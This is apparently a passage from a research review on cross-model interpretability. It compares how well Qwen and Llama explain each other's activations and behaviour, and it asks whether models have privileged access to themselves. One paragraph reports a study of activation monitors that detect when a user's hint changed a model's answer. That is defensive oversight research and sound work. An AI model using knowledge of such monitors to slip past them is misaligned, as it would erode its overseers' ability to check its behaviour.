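In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) show that it matters which layers of two models are paired. Their method learns both the pairing and the map between the layers. Across 42 pairs of models drawn from a set of seven, it reconstructed one model's activations from another's more faithfully than earlier methods, most of which fix the pairing in advance.

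The table shows that the extra parameters didn't make up for a poor connection to the activations, so it can't show how much a larger explainer would help if it could read them properly.

### How similarity affects the scores

Llama 3 8B has the same architecture as the subject and nearly the same training, and it explained the subject as well as the subject explained itself. A model this similar to the subject can therefore have the same advantage as the subject itself.

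The team measured similarity by running each explainer and the subject on the same text and comparing where the subject's SAE features would be active. The similarity was 94% for Llama 3 8B, 89% for the Instruct version, 54% for the 70B model with its pre-trained projection, and 0.1% for Qwen. The scores on full activations follow the same order.

However, the figure for Qwen doesn't mean that Qwen and Llama represent different things. Two networks trained separately can hold the same information in different coordinates, just as two maps of a city can use different grids, and a direct comparison of the numbers will then show almost no similarity. What the measure captures is mostly whether the explainer can read the subject's activations without a translation. (It's also unclear how Qwen received them. The paper lists Qwen among the models whose width requires a projection, but its appendix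 gives Qwen the same width as Llama 3.1 8B.)

Translations may work better between related models. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) used linear maps to transfer information about the importance of reasoning steps from one model to another. The maps worked better between DeepSeek models than between models from different families. A less similar explainer may therefore also have a worse projection, which makes it hard to separate the effect of similarity from the effect of projection quality.

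Having to learn a translation would also explain why Qwen learned more slowly. A separate model scored how well each explainer's descriptions matched Neuronpedia's. With 1,024 training features per layer, 0.8% of the full set, Llama reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached only 35% of its own final score, which was lower than Llama's.

Results for a second subject, Gemma 2 9B, show that similarity isn't the only factor. The same kind of judge scored descriptions of Gemma's SAE features, giving Gemma's own descriptions 43.5 points out of 100, Llama 3.1 8B's 34.5, and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma's 57.1. The tuned version's better instruction following seems to have outweighed its small loss of similarity. For Llama, though, the instruction-tuned version did slightly worse.

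### Qwen and Llama explain each other

Qwen's low scores on Llama's features could mean that Qwen is a poor explainer of any model. Testing this requires a crossed comparison, which the other two tasks provide, because Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each explained both models. (Input ablation used the Instruct version of Llama.) An *exact match* means that the explainer correctly predicted both whether the answer changes and what it will be. The F1 score covers only whether it changes. In the column headings, the explainer comes first:

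| Task and measure | Qwen on Qwen | Llama on Qwen | Qwen on Llama | Llama on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, exact match | 64.0 | 54.1 | 41.7 | 48.6 |
| Patching, F1 | 80.2 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| Input ablation, exact match | 62.7 | 14.6 | 33.1 | 18.2 |
| Input ablation, F1 | 73.4 | 52.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 |

With $y_{es}$ for the score of explainer $e$ on subject $s$, Qwen's general lead as an explainer is

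$$\frac{(y_{QQ} + y_{QL}) - (y_{LQ} + y_{LL})}{2}$$

and the average advantage of explaining oneself, which measures the interaction, is

$$\frac{(y_{QQ} + y_{LL}) - (y_{LQ} + y_{QL})}{2}$$

The four rows then give:

| Task and measure | Qwen's general lead | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Patching, exact match | 1.5 | 8.4 |
| Patching, F1 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Input ablation, exact match | 31.5 | 16.6 |
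| Input ablation, F1 | 11.1 | 9.9 |

Li and colleagues write that on input ablation, Qwen explains both models better than Llama does, while each model still explains itself better than it explains the other. The figures support this for exact matches. By F1, though, Qwen's lead in explaining Llama is only 1.2 points, within the margin of error. On patching, Qwen has almost no overall lead, and Llama is clearly better than Qwen at explaining itself.

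The patching result rules out a single scale of explainer ability. If each explainer had one level of ability and each subject one level of difficulty, the explainer that did better on Qwen would also do better on Llama. But the order reverses, and no change of scale can undo that. For explainers of this kind, the advice to use the strongest one available is therefore incomplete, because which one is strongest depends on the subject.

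Input ablation shows a different kind of reversal. Qwen appears much easier to explain than Llama when Qwen is the only explainer (62.7 against 33.1), but Llama appears easier when Llama is the only explainer (18.2 against 14.6). Relying on a single explainer can therefore mislead comparisons between whole models, as it can between layers.

The evidence for this second reversal is weaker. Llama's exact-match scores are low, and training didn't improve them. An untrained copy scored 21.0 on itself, mostly by repeating the hint. The reversal is clearer in F1, at 58.2 against 52.4. But the two subjects had different mixes of questions. Removing the hint changed the answer in 67% of Qwen's test cases and 37% of Llama's, so part of any difference between subjects may come from the questions. Comparing two explainers on one subject avoids this problem, because both answer the same questions.

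### Knowing what the subject would say

The projection can't explain the own-model advantage in input ablation, where the explainers receive no activations. In patching, it can explain only part of the advantage, because each model predicted its own behaviour better without the inserted activation than the other model did with it. When the team removed the activation from the prompt, Qwen's exact-match score on itself fell from 64.0 to 59.9, still above the 54.1 that Llama scored on Qwen with the activation. Llama's score on itself fell from 48.6 to 45.2, still above the 41.7 that Qwen scored on Llama with the activation.

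This is probably because both tasks involve predicting the subject's answer, and a model can often predict its own answer to a question by working the question out. If Llama wrongly places a city in Spain, an explainer built from Llama will probably predict Spain too. The explainer's own knowledge caused errors when it exceeded the subject's, but it is useful when the two models have the same knowledge.

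Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Introspective Coupling*, a follow-up from the same group. They trained Qwen3 8B to explain the effects of hints, but used training answers that described Llama's behaviour. The correct answers for the two models agree on only 53% of the examples. A penalty during training kept Qwen's ordinary answers close to its original ones. After training, Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's. They were right about Qwen 69% of the time, compared with 88% after training on answers that described Qwen's own behaviour.

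In related models trained on their own earlier behaviour, Guo and colleagues replaced activations and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations didn't track its current behaviour. This suggests the explanation reuses much of the computation that produces the answer. If so, a model trained to explain another model may keep describing itself to some extent, which would lower its scores for explaining the other model in the two-by-two comparison.

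*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that privileged access of this kind isn't introspection in a strong sense, because a model can predict its own answers by simulating itself, without representing anything about its internal states. The paper also shows that an explainer can seem to have privileged access when it doesn't. An earlier study had asked Llama 3.1 8B to predict labels calculated from its own activations, but simple classifiers that received only the embeddings of the input words did as well or better. When comparing explainers, whether the advantage counts as introspection matters less than whether it changes the scores, and simulation is enough to change them.

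The advantage may also depend little on access to one particular run of the model. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained small monitors to detect whether a user's hint had caused a model to change its answer. Some monitors used the model's internal states from the original conversation, while others used the same model's states from a reformatted or paraphrased copy. Across four models, the average AUC was 0.96 to 0.98 with the original states and 0.95 to 0.97 with a reformatted copy. The average lead over the best alternative was at most 0.014, though the lead was often larger in cases where paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint mattered. So most of the information useful for this task was also available from the same model's states on much the same text.

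### A crossed comparison with no own-model advantage

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same pair of models and found no such advantage. Its questions came from behaviour that models showed in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The agent's experiments became yes-or-no questions about whether a given prompt edit would change a given behaviour.

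The team trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions about themselves and on questions about each other. After training, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. In a separate test, trained Qwen models came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and read only the conversation.

The two results may differ because the explainers had to predict different things. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which a model can work out while answering a question about it. For ordinary conversations, the explainers had to predict how often a behaviour appears over many long responses, which is much harder to simulate in one step. Privileged access may therefore depend on the task as well as on the two models.

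Karvonen and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAE descriptions while it answered the questions. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of two subjects. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the resulting behaviour, but when an edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly stated that the feature caused it only 0.6% of the time. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders normally start as copies of their subject, so an explainer that closely matches its subject isn't guaranteed to produce useful explanations.

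### Explainers that receive only passages

Most explainers in automated interpretability read only marked passages, so they need no projection, and sharing the subject's activation coordinates doesn't help them. The large gaps on full activations are therefore a poor guide to how these explainers would compare. General ability to find patterns in text probably matters more for them than similarity to the subject.

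A smaller advantage could still carry over, since similarity also helped in input ablation, where explainers receive only text. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a similar advantage in written explanations of models' answers. Models from other families used these explanations to predict how the explained model would answer related questions. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from models in other families, even stronger ones. Some of the benefit may come from access to the model's own written reasoning, but the effect also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing before they answer.

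But explaining an answer, where the explainer can draw on what it would do itself, is different from finding what a set of passages has in common. The passages give every model the same evidence, so resembling the subject helps only if similar models detect the pattern more easily. The closest evidence is Choi and colleagues' Llama explainer, which scored slightly higher on its own model's neurons than the GPT-4o-mini explainer it had learned from, perhaps only because of its extra round of training. A direct test would have Qwen and Llama each describe SAE features of both models from the same marked passages, with one scorer from a third model family.
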